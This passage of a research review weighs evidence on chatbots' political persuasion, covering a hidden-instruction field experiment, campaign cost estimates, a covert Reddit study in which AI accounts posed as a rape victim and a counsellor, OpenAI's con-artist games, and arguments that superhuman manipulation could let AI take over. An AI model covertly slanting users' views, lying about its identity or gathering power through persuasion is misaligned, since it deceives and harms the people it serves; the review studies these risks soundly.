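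A pilot on the same platform suggests that hidden instructions can work better when the subject is sure to come up. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had hidden instructions to argue to a random half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the effect had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer statistically significant. The pilot's instructions were also more forceful than the ones about basic income, so the pilot doesn't isolate the effect of guaranteeing the topic.

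### What users noticed

The remarks were short and infrequent, but participants with the slanted assistant were more likely than those who had the unmodified one throughout to say that their assistant seemed biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent were not detectably lower. But the researchers were paying them to use it, so the message count is weak evidence of whether they would have left a commercial product.

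A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, which would make the attempt easier to spot. Velez and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode soon made the news. The team also generated replies to participants' real opening messages under instructions to persuade openly, and scored them with a separate AI model trained to predict what users prefer. These replies scored 0.41 SD lower than the subtle ones, but this is only a predicted preference because no participant saw them.

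The experiment covered one issue. Opinions on it should be easy to change, and it relates to many everyday subjects. The experiment also paid for conversations and added economic topics, which created more opportunities to influence opinions than ordinary use would.

Other features of the design make the result less reassuring. The instructions were deliberately cautious, and the team changed only the system prompt, whereas a developer could train a model to persuade. A company could also slant a chatbot's choice of sources, which might persuade users without any remarks they would notice. Participants had used the assistant for only a month when the hidden persuasion began, and their consent form had warned them they might see persuasive information.

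### Buying a conversation

A political campaign has a harder task than the company that runs a chatbot, because the campaign must first get people to talk to its chatbot. Simon expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

In an experiment with 5,198 people, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. In another experiment, on three issues, chatbots were no more persuasive than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

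The team then tried to recruit people for conversations outside these experiments. They ran adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, some of which offered $1 for doing so. They also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. To get a cost per persuaded voter, they divided the cost of each conversation by the 5-point lasting effect.

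| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment, through Meta adverts | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

Simon cites the range from the published version, $48 to $75 compared with $100, as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. But the comparison depends heavily on how much of each method's effect survives outside an experiment. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive in a real YouTube advert. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% for the advert and assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

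An advert that costs 5 cents per view and has an effect of 5 points in the survey costs $1 per persuaded voter if the full effect survives. The cost rises to about $7 if 14% survives, which is the median expert's figure, and to $100 if 1% survives. The advert is cheaper than every chatbot option if just over 2% of its effect survives. Its price is also debatable, because the 5 cents comes from campaign practitioners' experience in 2024, while Google's own figures imply less than a cent per view. If the chatbot kept only half of its effect, its cost per persuaded voter would double.

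Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions about effectiveness, and report that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than those on Prolific. Their figure for the price of a conversation, between $2.39 and $3.68, is more reliable because they paid for conversations on Meta and knew what Prolific charges. They did not measure the effect in the field, which determines whether that price is good value.

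The number of people who can be recruited to talk to a chatbot is also limited. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert that offered payment, and 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Multiplying 0.9% by the 5-point effect of a conversation gives about 0.04 points per person who saw the advert, close to the 0.05 points assumed for a YouTube viewer. By these figures, a chatbot advert and an ordinary one have about the same average effect per person who sees them, but the chatbot's effect is concentrated in the few people who talk to it.

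Newer models may persuade more of the people who talk to them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. If a newer chatbot were twice as persuasive, the cost per persuaded voter would halve, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to talk to the chatbot.

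Simon's argument applies best to persuaders who have to find an audience. It is weaker when people are exposed automatically, as in a social media feed, or have already gone to a chatbot for advice.

### How often people bring up politics

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations.

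Political conversations were similarly rare on the platform built by Velez and colleagues. About 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion, while 4.5% were everyday questions about money and work.

A small share of conversations can still involve a substantial share of people. If each conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, someone who had 65 conversations over eight weeks, as participants in the field experiment did, would have about a 28% chance of discussing elections at least once. The true share of users who do so is probably lower, because election conversations are likely to cluster among people who follow politics. Velez and colleagues add that these people's views tend to be the hardest to change.

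The September figures also came from a quiet period. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, a tenfold rise. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. Free Systems reaches a similar conclusion in *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, but it also uses Anthropic's data, so the analysis doesn't show whether users of other chatbots behave the same way.

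Few people ask an AI system how to vote on an obscure ballot measure or a local judge, but a slanted answer might have a large effect on those who do. They are already paying attention and may not have an opinion yet. Lin and colleagues found much larger shifts on a psychedelics ballot measure than on Trump and Harris.

However, usage logs can't show whether any answer changed a vote. They also miss harm that involves no persuasion. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong. A wrong registration deadline could keep someone from voting without changing their opinion of any candidate. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey that McQue cites, and 42% of those users search for information with them.

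### What the midterms can and can't show

Campaigns used AI heavily in the 2026 midterms. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects reports of this use and argues that they show no sign of the persuasive power found in experiments.

Some campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, which is close to what the experiments tested. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted. More people may have stayed long enough to be persuaded, since conversations in the large British experiment averaged nine minutes.

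If everyone who replied had a conversation with the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues measured, texting 100,000 people would win about 85 votes. This estimate is probably too high, because some people reply once and stop. It is also calculated rather than measured, since nobody compared these voters with a randomly chosen group that the campaign did not contact. The reply rate comes from a single campaign, and others may have done better or worse.

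Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it by Republicans. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages were changing minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli calls this the most compelling part of the evidence.

A polling error is weaker evidence of the effect of AI adverts than it looks, because it combines everything the polls missed. Pollsters may have reached too few Democrats or misjudged who would turn out, and voters may have changed their minds late for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI adverts moved the result one point towards Republicans while everything else moved it five points towards Democrats, the polls would be off by four points. They would be off by the same amount if the adverts had no effect and everything else moved the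 result four points towards Democrats. The same error could also occur if the adverts drove voters away.

A polling error could reveal only persuasion that came too late for the polls to record. If an advert changed minds in September and the change lasted, the October polls would already include it, so it would not cause a polling error. Persuasion by both parties could also cancel out.

The election result doesn't show whether the adverts worked either. Republicans spent more on them and lost badly, but they might have lost by more without them, and parties often spend most where they are in trouble. If an AI-generated advert replaced one made by people, the effect of using AI would be the difference between the two adverts' effects, which could be close to zero even if both worked. This evidence also doesn't test whether a long conversation with a chatbot changes minds.

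The midterm results are evidence against very large effects. If AI had moved most voters by the 10 or more points seen in experiments, mostly in one direction, it would be hard to explain why the party that spent far more on AI adverts did worse than expected. But the field experiment and the reply rate suggest effects of around a point or less. Effects that small could still decide a close race, but they can't be detected in an election result when polls can be off by four points.

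A campaign could measure the effect of texting voters by texting a random half of a list and surveying everyone later. If 1.7% replied and the effect on them was 5 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only 0.085 points. The study would need more than five million people in each group to detect that difference reliably, assuming that about half of voters favour each candidate.

A more efficient design would randomly assign people, only after they reply, to either a persuasive conversation or one about something harmless. Because everyone in the comparison has replied, the expected difference is the full 5 points, and about 1,600 people in each group would be enough. The campaign would have to text roughly 185,000 voters to get that many replies, and more to allow for people who ignore the follow-up survey. The reply rate would show how much of the electorate the result applies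 to.

### Covert influence operations

Governments and companies that hide their identity also struggle to find an audience. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

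This is good evidence that being able to write unlimited text doesn't guarantee readers. It is weaker evidence about how persuasive the text was, because the scale measures spread rather than changes of opinion, and even a well-written post can't persuade people who never see it. The first report is also from 2024, so we can learn little from it about newer models.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that such accounts have changed anyone's mind, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. Fake accounts could also influence people without convincing arguments, for instance by making an opinion look more common than it is.

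Published cases are a biased sample because investigators are likely to miss campaigns that pass for ordinary opinion. OpenAI can detect misuse of its own models, but its logs don't cover operations that run open models on their own computers. Anthropic found that about 0.002% of the American conversations in its September sample, or roughly five, broke its rules on election integrity. That figure covers only how often people misuse one company's app. It doesn't measure reach, since a single conversation could produce posts for thousands of readers or for none.

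## How claims about future persuasive power are derived

The small effects measured in everyday use come from the chatbots of 2025 and 2026. To predict how persuasive later ones will be, forecasters assume that an existing result will carry over to a new model or setting. They may extend a trend line, rely on a benchmark score, generalise from a contest with human experts, or reason from what a very capable AI ought to be able to do.

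### Extending a trend line

In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasive effect of 17 models, then related the effects to the computing power that developers had used for each model's initial training. The result was a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

effect = *a* + 1.59 × log₁₀(*C*),

where *C* is the computing power and *a* is a constant for each study. Every tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 percentage points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The leading models of the time had an effect of 10.6 points, so the line implies about 12.2 points for a model trained with ten times their computing power. A hundredfold increase adds 3.19 points, for a total of about 13.8.

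This is a modest forecast. If the same trend line holds, an effect of 20 points would require about 800,000 times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025. The team also tried a flexible curve, but it did not predict the results significantly better than the straight line. This supports using the straight line within the range of models tested, but doesn't show whether the trend bends beyond that range.

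The best evidence for how persuasiveness changes with scale comes from open models that the researchers post-trained identically, which kept differences in training method from affecting the comparison. These models gained 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computing power. The largest, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, used about a thirteenth of the computing power estimated for Grok-3, the largest commercial model in the study. A model trained with ten times as much computing power as Grok-3 would therefore use more than a hundred times as much as any of the models that best isolate the effect of scale.

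Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the trend was nearly flat, at 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computing power (−1.18 to 1.85). Outside estimates suggest Grok-3 used about 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o, so it should be 1.7 points more persuasive based on the overall trend, but it was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

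Scale may still matter despite the flat trend, because the trend's interval includes 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and differences in post-training could hide a real benefit. But the forecast is about commercial models like these, and their post-training can matter a lot. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be equal in size differ by 3.50 points, as much as the forecast's trend line would predict from a 160-fold increase in computing power. Forecasting a commercial model's persuasiveness therefore also requires predicting how its developer will post-train it, and the trend line contains no information about that.

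### Newer models

In August and November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested seven later models on the minimum wage and on tuition fees for undocumented immigrants. They measured how much each chatbot changed the share of people who agreed with the position it argued for. Grok 4 was tested both times, so the other models can be roughly compared against it.

| Developer | Lead over Grok 4 in August (minimum wage) | Lead over Grok 4 in November (minimum wage) |
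|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 3.2 pp | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 6.0 pp |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.4 pp | Gemini 3: 2.9 pp |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: −1.0 pp | GPT-5: 3.8 pp |

All three developers' newer models did better against Grok 4 than their older ones had, which fits a gradual rise in persuasiveness. The evidence is weak, though, because each effect has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so chance could explain most of the changes. Also, in August the chatbots argued only against a higher minimum wage, whereas in November they argued against whatever view the participant held.

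Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased persuasiveness. Their main evidence is that the August models beat a campaign advert on immigration, raising support by 20.3 points compared with 13.5 for the advert, while an older Claude model had only matched such adverts in their previous study. This suggests that newer chatbots persuade better, but the researchers did not vary capability separately from the other differences between models. Grok 4 also fits their explanation poorly. Its developer, xAI, reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult academic exam, yet it was the least persuasive model in November.

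Techniques may not carry over from one model to the next. The prompt that tells a chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence had worked best in the British experiments, and Chen and colleagues reused it word for word in August. In November, GPT-5 had an effect of 11.0 points with an information prompt and 20.4 points when told simply to persuade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger effect with the information prompt, at 20.3 points compared with 17.4.

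To look for an explanation, the team had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Attitudes changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, for instance by signing a petition, but not detectably more in those where it cited sources and numbers. These are correlations, and a chatbot may well wait until people agree before urging them to act. Still, they are a reason not to assume that future models will become more persuasive only by supplying more facts.

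### Scores from raters and simulated users

Measuring changes of opinion takes thousands of participants, so developers also use quicker tests. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a safety report from September 2024, describes one based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. OpenAI had its models write replies to existing posts. In 3,000 evaluations, human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of AI and human replies from 1 to 5.

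GPT-4o scored at the 78th percentile, meaning that a randomly chosen GPT-4o reply had about a 78% chance of getting a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. The score doesn't show whether GPT-4o changed anyone's mind, because the evaluators were judging arguments addressed to somebody else.

The percentile is also a poor measure of how the model compares with the best human writers. If a model's replies always scored 3, while 78% of human replies scored 2 and the rest scored 5, the model would be at the 78th percentile even though 22% of human replies were far better. OpenAI treated anything above the 95th percentile as "clear superhuman performance", but a model could pass that mark and still score far below 4% of human replies.

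Scores on this test are hard to compare over time. OpenAI's December 2024 version of the card puts GPT-4o and the o1 models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 was at the 50th percentile in the September card, but Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* later reported OpenAI's figure for it as the 38th. A change in the human replies, the evaluators or the grading could cause such a shift even if the models stayed the same.

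OpenAI also ran two games in which one model tried to influence another. In MakeMePay, a model played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. In MakeMeSay, the model tried to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without noticing the trick. OpenAI tested some models before and after adding safety measures.

| Model | ChangeMyView percentile | Got a payment from GPT-4o | Got GPT-4o to say the codeword |
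|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 1.1% | 26.2% |
| o1-mini, before safety measures | 68.4 | 14.8% | 48.1% |
| o1-preview, before safety measures | 75.7 | 25.8% | 49.8% |
| o1-preview, after safety measures | 81.8 | 11.6% | 49.0% |

The tests rank the models differently. Evaluators found o1-mini less persuasive than GPT-4o, but o1-mini extracted a payment 13 times as often. A claim that one of them is "more persuasive" therefore depends on which test is used.

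The games are cheap and safe to run, and they can show whether a model will attempt a con. After OpenAI added safety measures, o1-mini's success rate in MakeMePay fell from 14.8% to 0.7%, mainly because it refused to play the con artist. This result measures the model's willingness to con rather than its skill. Inferring how often it could con a person requires assuming that people respond as GPT-4o does, even though GPT-4o had no real money to lose and had never been cheated.

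To validate a simulated user, researchers would have to check whether the models that influence it most also influence people most. This matters because even the reward model in the British experiments, which Hackenburg and colleagues had trained on tens of thousands of real conversations, improved open models far more than commercial ones. OpenAI's games were not based on such training data.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

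Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on r/ChangeMyView itself. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without telling the forum's users. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous extended abstract, reports that the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, which another model guessed from their posting history. For community-aligned replies, the researchers trained GPT-4o on earlier replies that had earned deltas.

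| Type of reply | Share earning a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among expert users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human replies | 2.7% | – | – |

The often-quoted 98th percentile can refer to the generic replies among all users or to the personalised replies among experts (users who had earned at least 30 deltas). Either way, it ranks the AI's success rate against those of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year.

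The experiment randomised the kind of AI reply, but not whether a reply came from an AI or a human. Human users chose which posts to answer, how much effort to make and when to reply, and some may have replied after the post's author had lost interest. The AI accounts answered only posts that needed no recent knowledge. For each post, the models drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best. The researchers adjusted for how quickly replies appeared, but not for all these differences.

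More than half of the posts later disappeared from the forum, and the analysis covered only the remaining 478. This could bias the results if a poster's reaction to the replies affected whether the post stayed up. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. The comment count probably includes follow-up comments, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, but it is less than half the rate for generic replies.

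A delta is also not a measured effect in the sense used here, because a poster who was ready to reconsider might have given it to whoever made the obvious objection first. To find out what the AI added, the researchers could have left a random group of posts without an AI reply and compared how often posters in each group awarded a delta to anyone. To compare the AI with humans, they could have recruited skilled forum users to answer a random share of the posts.

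In the experiment, personalised replies did about as well as generic ones. This fits the small benefit of personalisation in the British experiments, although samples of this size could easily miss a difference of several points.

In an article from October 2026, Linch compares the 78th percentile from OpenAI's test with the 98th from Reddit and suggests that typical experiments underestimate what models can do. But the two figures are on different scales, so a persuader could get both with the same ability. The 78th percentile is the chance of beating a single human reply, and the 98th is a rank among users' long-run averages. Suppose luck and topic make individual replies vary in quality with an SD of 1, for humans and AI alike, and users' average quality varies with an SD of only 0.5. An AI whose average is 1.16 above the typical user's would then beat a random human reply 78% of the time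 and have a higher average than 99% of users.

The generic and personalised replies in the Reddit experiment came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama, although Linch attributes the result to GPT-4o. Only the community-aligned replies, which ranked lowest, came from GPT-4o alone.

Linch finds it more important that the accounts lied readily, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the study unethical but argues that the deception makes it more realistic, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. This is a fair point about the setting, but the study still lacks a control group. The forum's moderators, quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, called the experiment unauthorised and wrong.

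The abstract goes well beyond its data when it describes the AI's rank as approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk. The AI was more successful than nearly all of the forum's users at earning deltas, but it earned them from people who had invited others to change their minds. This falls far short of having power over people who have not invited persuasion.

### Beating human experts

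The contests with debaters and canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* are much better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to talk with an AI or a human. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. The researchers estimated that a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of matching the AI's average.

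By that standard the AI was already superhuman, but its lead disappeared when it was limited to human length and speed. A human debater would need almost nine minutes to write a reply of the AI's usual length. Few people would wait that long in a chat, so the format favours faster writers.

In other formats, speed should matter less. A human can spend a week writing a leaflet, and on the telephone an AI can't talk much faster than a human without becoming hard to follow. If speed and volume explain AI's lead over humans, that lead should shrink in speech and in prepared text. The earlier meta-analysis, which found AI and humans about equally persuasive, mostly in single written messages, fits this prediction, though it covered older models. Nobody has yet run the same contest between AI and humans by voice.

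The amount people will read also limits how much an AI can gain from volume. Six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute, or half of a typical 14-minute conversation. The AI gained about 4 points by tripling its factual claims to 37, so on the researchers' logarithmic scale, another 4 points would require tripling them again, to more than 110. At the same number of words per claim, reading them would take over 20 minutes.

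The lead still matters, because a campaign that persuades people by text message gains just as much whether the AI outperforms humans through speed or through insight. But a lead based on speed gives little reason to expect AI to outperform humans at tasks such as negotiating a treaty or winning over a colleague during years of working together.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, uses a stricter definition of superhuman, under which an AI must be meaningfully better than the most gifted humans in several important respects, such as being better than Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Linch places the models of mid-2026 between professionals and the best humans in experiments, and between ordinary people and professionals in the real world. Two people could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether AI is superhuman if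 one defines it as winning a timed chat and the other as outdoing great politicians.

### Arguments without measurements

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in a short social media post that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence. He gave no definition, date or reason. The prediction is too vague to be of much use for forecasting, because it has arguably come true if winning a timed chat counts, but not by Linch's standard.

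In the same year, Burtell and Woodside argued that personalised persuasion would act as a "dramatic force multiplier", citing figures on how much customers value personalised recommendations. But customers can value relevant recommendations without changing their minds about anything, and in later experiments profiling people added little to chatbots' effects. They also argued that chatbots would gain influence by forming long relationships with their users, and pointed to Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between humans. Conversation length is evidence of engagement rather than persuasion, and no experiment has yet tested whether a chatbot that someone has relied on for years can change their politics.

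*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) instead starts from honest persuasion, arguing that the easiest way to get people to do something is to show them, truthfully, that it benefits them. A very capable AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the other person and itself. Its ability to persuade honestly is therefore a lower bound on how persuasive it could be, and any skill at manipulation would add to that.

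Binder reasons from the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as things he could trade. Johnson found out what each senator wanted, arranged exchanges that left them better off, and gained influence from every deal, even though many of them disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could arrange far more trades. Each person would be right to accept their deal, because they would lose something by refusing and would barely slow the AI down. But together, the deals might give the AI more power than any of those people wanted it to have.

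This argument doesn't depend on rhetorical tricks or human weaknesses, so evidence that people resist manipulation would not refute it. However, the lower bound depends on how many good deals are available. Johnson had committee seats to hand out, and an AI with nothing to offer and no access to people's private wishes could not make similar deals. Binder expects AI to gain things to offer and learn people's wishes as they turn to it for help, which is plausible but assumes that they let it act as a broker. The argument also applies better to actions than to beliefs. A deal can't make a conspiracy theory more credible, and few voters gain much personally from switching candidates.

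Competition between AIs could also reduce the influence each one gains, since people could take the best offer. Binder accepts this but suspects that a slightly better AI would find better trades, use the proceeds to improve its position, and pull further ahead. This would depend on how quickly rivals catch up, which is more a question about markets than persuasion. Researchers could test the first step, finding better trades, by giving some groups of negotiators an AI broker and others a human one, then comparing the deals they reach and how much each broker keeps.

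Linch's own argument has five steps:

1. AI persuasion is within the human range today.
2. It can go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and likeliest ways that AI could take over.
4. Even without a takeover, it could do catastrophic harm, for example by spreading false beliefs while society is trying to manage the arrival of superhuman AI.
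5. People should therefore do much more to reduce the danger.

The experiments support the first step, but the argument's urgency comes from the second. Success in short conversations is some evidence for the second step, though Linch's definition of persuasion also includes building relationships, changing people's beliefs about what others will do, and founding ideologies, none of which those conversations tested. The third and fourth steps describe what superhuman persuasion would do if it arrived, so they could be right even if it never does.

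After reports in late 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch came to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before fully automated AI research. No new result about persuasion prompted the change. The expected order depends as much on how fast other abilities develop as on progress in persuasion, so Altman's "well before" claim is hard to defend with evidence about persuasion alone. Linch's and Binder's arguments are also not fully independent, since Binder credits discussions with Linch as the inspiration for the essay.

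### Persuasion in safety rules

Developers have used some of these measurements to decide whether a model is safe to release. When OpenAI (2024) assessed o1, it rated each model's risk in several areas as low, medium, high or critical. Its rules allowed it to deploy only models rated medium or below once safety measures were in place. It rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" for persuasion because they wrote about as persuasively as humans but did not outperform top human writers. The evidence was the ChangeMyView test, the games and a comparison of short political messages. OpenAI therefore based its decision to deploy them partly on evaluators' opinions of arguments and on conversations between two models.

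OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in this way when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It planned to address persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations.

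The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that developers who sign it must assess for their most capable models. The other three are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The section on manipulation is concerned with attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

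Both definitions describe larger effects than most experiments measure. A 10-point shift after a chat about pensions doesn't establish that a model could manipulate a whole population, and a low score in MakeMePay doesn't rule out its deceiving a minister. A developer assessing this risk has to extrapolate from such results, and its conclusion will depend heavily on how many people it assumes the model would reach.

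## Weighing measured effects against extrapolated claims

A measured effect is strong evidence about a narrow question. Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation with a chatbot moved voters' views of universal basic income by 0.36 SD within minutes, and there is little doubt that this chatbot had roughly this effect on these voters. An extrapolated claim, such as a forecast that AI will soon decide elections, is much broader and rests on weaker evidence.

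How much weight to give measured effects and extrapolated claims depends on what someone needs to know. A campaign manager considering chatbot canvassing next month should rely mainly on measured effects, because the chatbots and voters will be much like those researchers have studied. A government planning safeguards for 2030 has to extrapolate, because researchers can't yet test the models of 2030. Even a plan that assumes those models will persuade about as well as today's rests on an extrapolation.

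### Questions to ask of a claim

Four questions help to decide how much a piece of evidence should count:

1. Did researchers observe the outcome in people?
2. How far is the setting from the one in the claim?
3. Has the method predicted later results?
4. Would the result have been different if the claim were false?

*Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats randomised trials as the best way to measure influence because they involve observing people. An automated test can find a persuasive argument in a model's reply, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the context in which they read it.

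Researchers may have observed only part of what a claim describes. For chatbots to swing an election, voters have to discuss the election with a chatbot, change their preference, and keep the new preference until they vote, and chatbots on the other side must not win them back. Experiments have measured the change in preference well, but its duration less well. Usage logs suggest that these conversations are rare for most of the year, and nobody has measured how much rival chatbots would offset each other's effects.

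Estimates for a single topic show how much the setting can matter. Before their field experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment on Prolific to check that the two models on their platform could change views of basic income. In every row below, the AI argued against the participant's view.

| Setting | Effect on views of basic income |
|---|---|
| Prolific, one conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.82 SD |
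| Prolific, one conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.56 SD |
| Registered voters in the field study, one open conversation | 0.36 SD |
| Registered voters in the field study, eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 SD |

The 95% interval for the open conversation runs from 0.31 to 0.41 SD, so the figure for Claude Sonnet 5 on Prolific is about twice the upper end. Both results can be correct, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance within one study, not for differences between studies in participants, instructions to the chatbot or the spread of opinions (which determines the size of an SD). Applying a result elsewhere requires identifying such differences and judging which could change it.

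Survey experiments have predicted the results of other survey experiments fairly well. For example, a separate team at Dartmouth reproduced the fall in conspiracy beliefs. But they poorly predicted the results of the one long field experiment on a slanted assistant. Expert forecasts have not always been more accurate. Most of the researchers who forecast the effect of sycophantic advice on decisions got its direction wrong.

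Many older claims are too vague to check, but *Persuasion Tools*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay that predates these experiments, was fairly specific. It guessed that persuasion could improve a lot because many strategies work only once refined for a specific target. No human persuader has enough data or time to do this refining, but an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people.

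Hackenburg and colleagues later tested a smaller version of this idea. A reward model trained on earlier conversations made open models about 2 points more persuasive and commercial ones less than 1 point more persuasive. Using personal information also added less than 1 point. The essay was right that such data would help, but the gains so far are small. These results don't refute the essay's argument, which was about far more data, but they give little reason to trust the same reasoning about larger gains.

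### A worked update

The fourth question, whether the result would have differed if the claim were false, can be expressed in probabilities. Those in this example are invented.

A reader is 40% confident that chatbots move their users' political opinions by at least 5 points a year in ordinary use. Then a survey experiment finds that a persuasive conversation has a large effect. The reader thinks this result had a 95% chance of occurring if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false, because people who hear a good argument often change their minds, whether or not they would ever have heard it outside the experiment.

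Bayes' rule gives the new level of confidence. It works with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(result if true) ÷ P(result if false).

The old odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67, and the new odds are 0.67 × 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 0.79, which is a probability of 44%. Next, a field experiment finds an effect of less than 1 point. The reader gives this result a 70% chance if the claim is false, but still a 10% chance if it is true, since the researchers might have picked an unusual topic or a weak prompt.

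| Invented example | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 40% |
| Large effect in a survey experiment | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| Tiny effect in a field experiment | 10% | 70% | 10% |

The survey experiment barely changed the reader's confidence in the extrapolated claim, but it was still worth running. If it had found no effect, that confidence would have fallen from 40% to 14%, because an AI that can't persuade people who are paying attention is unlikely to persuade people who aren't.

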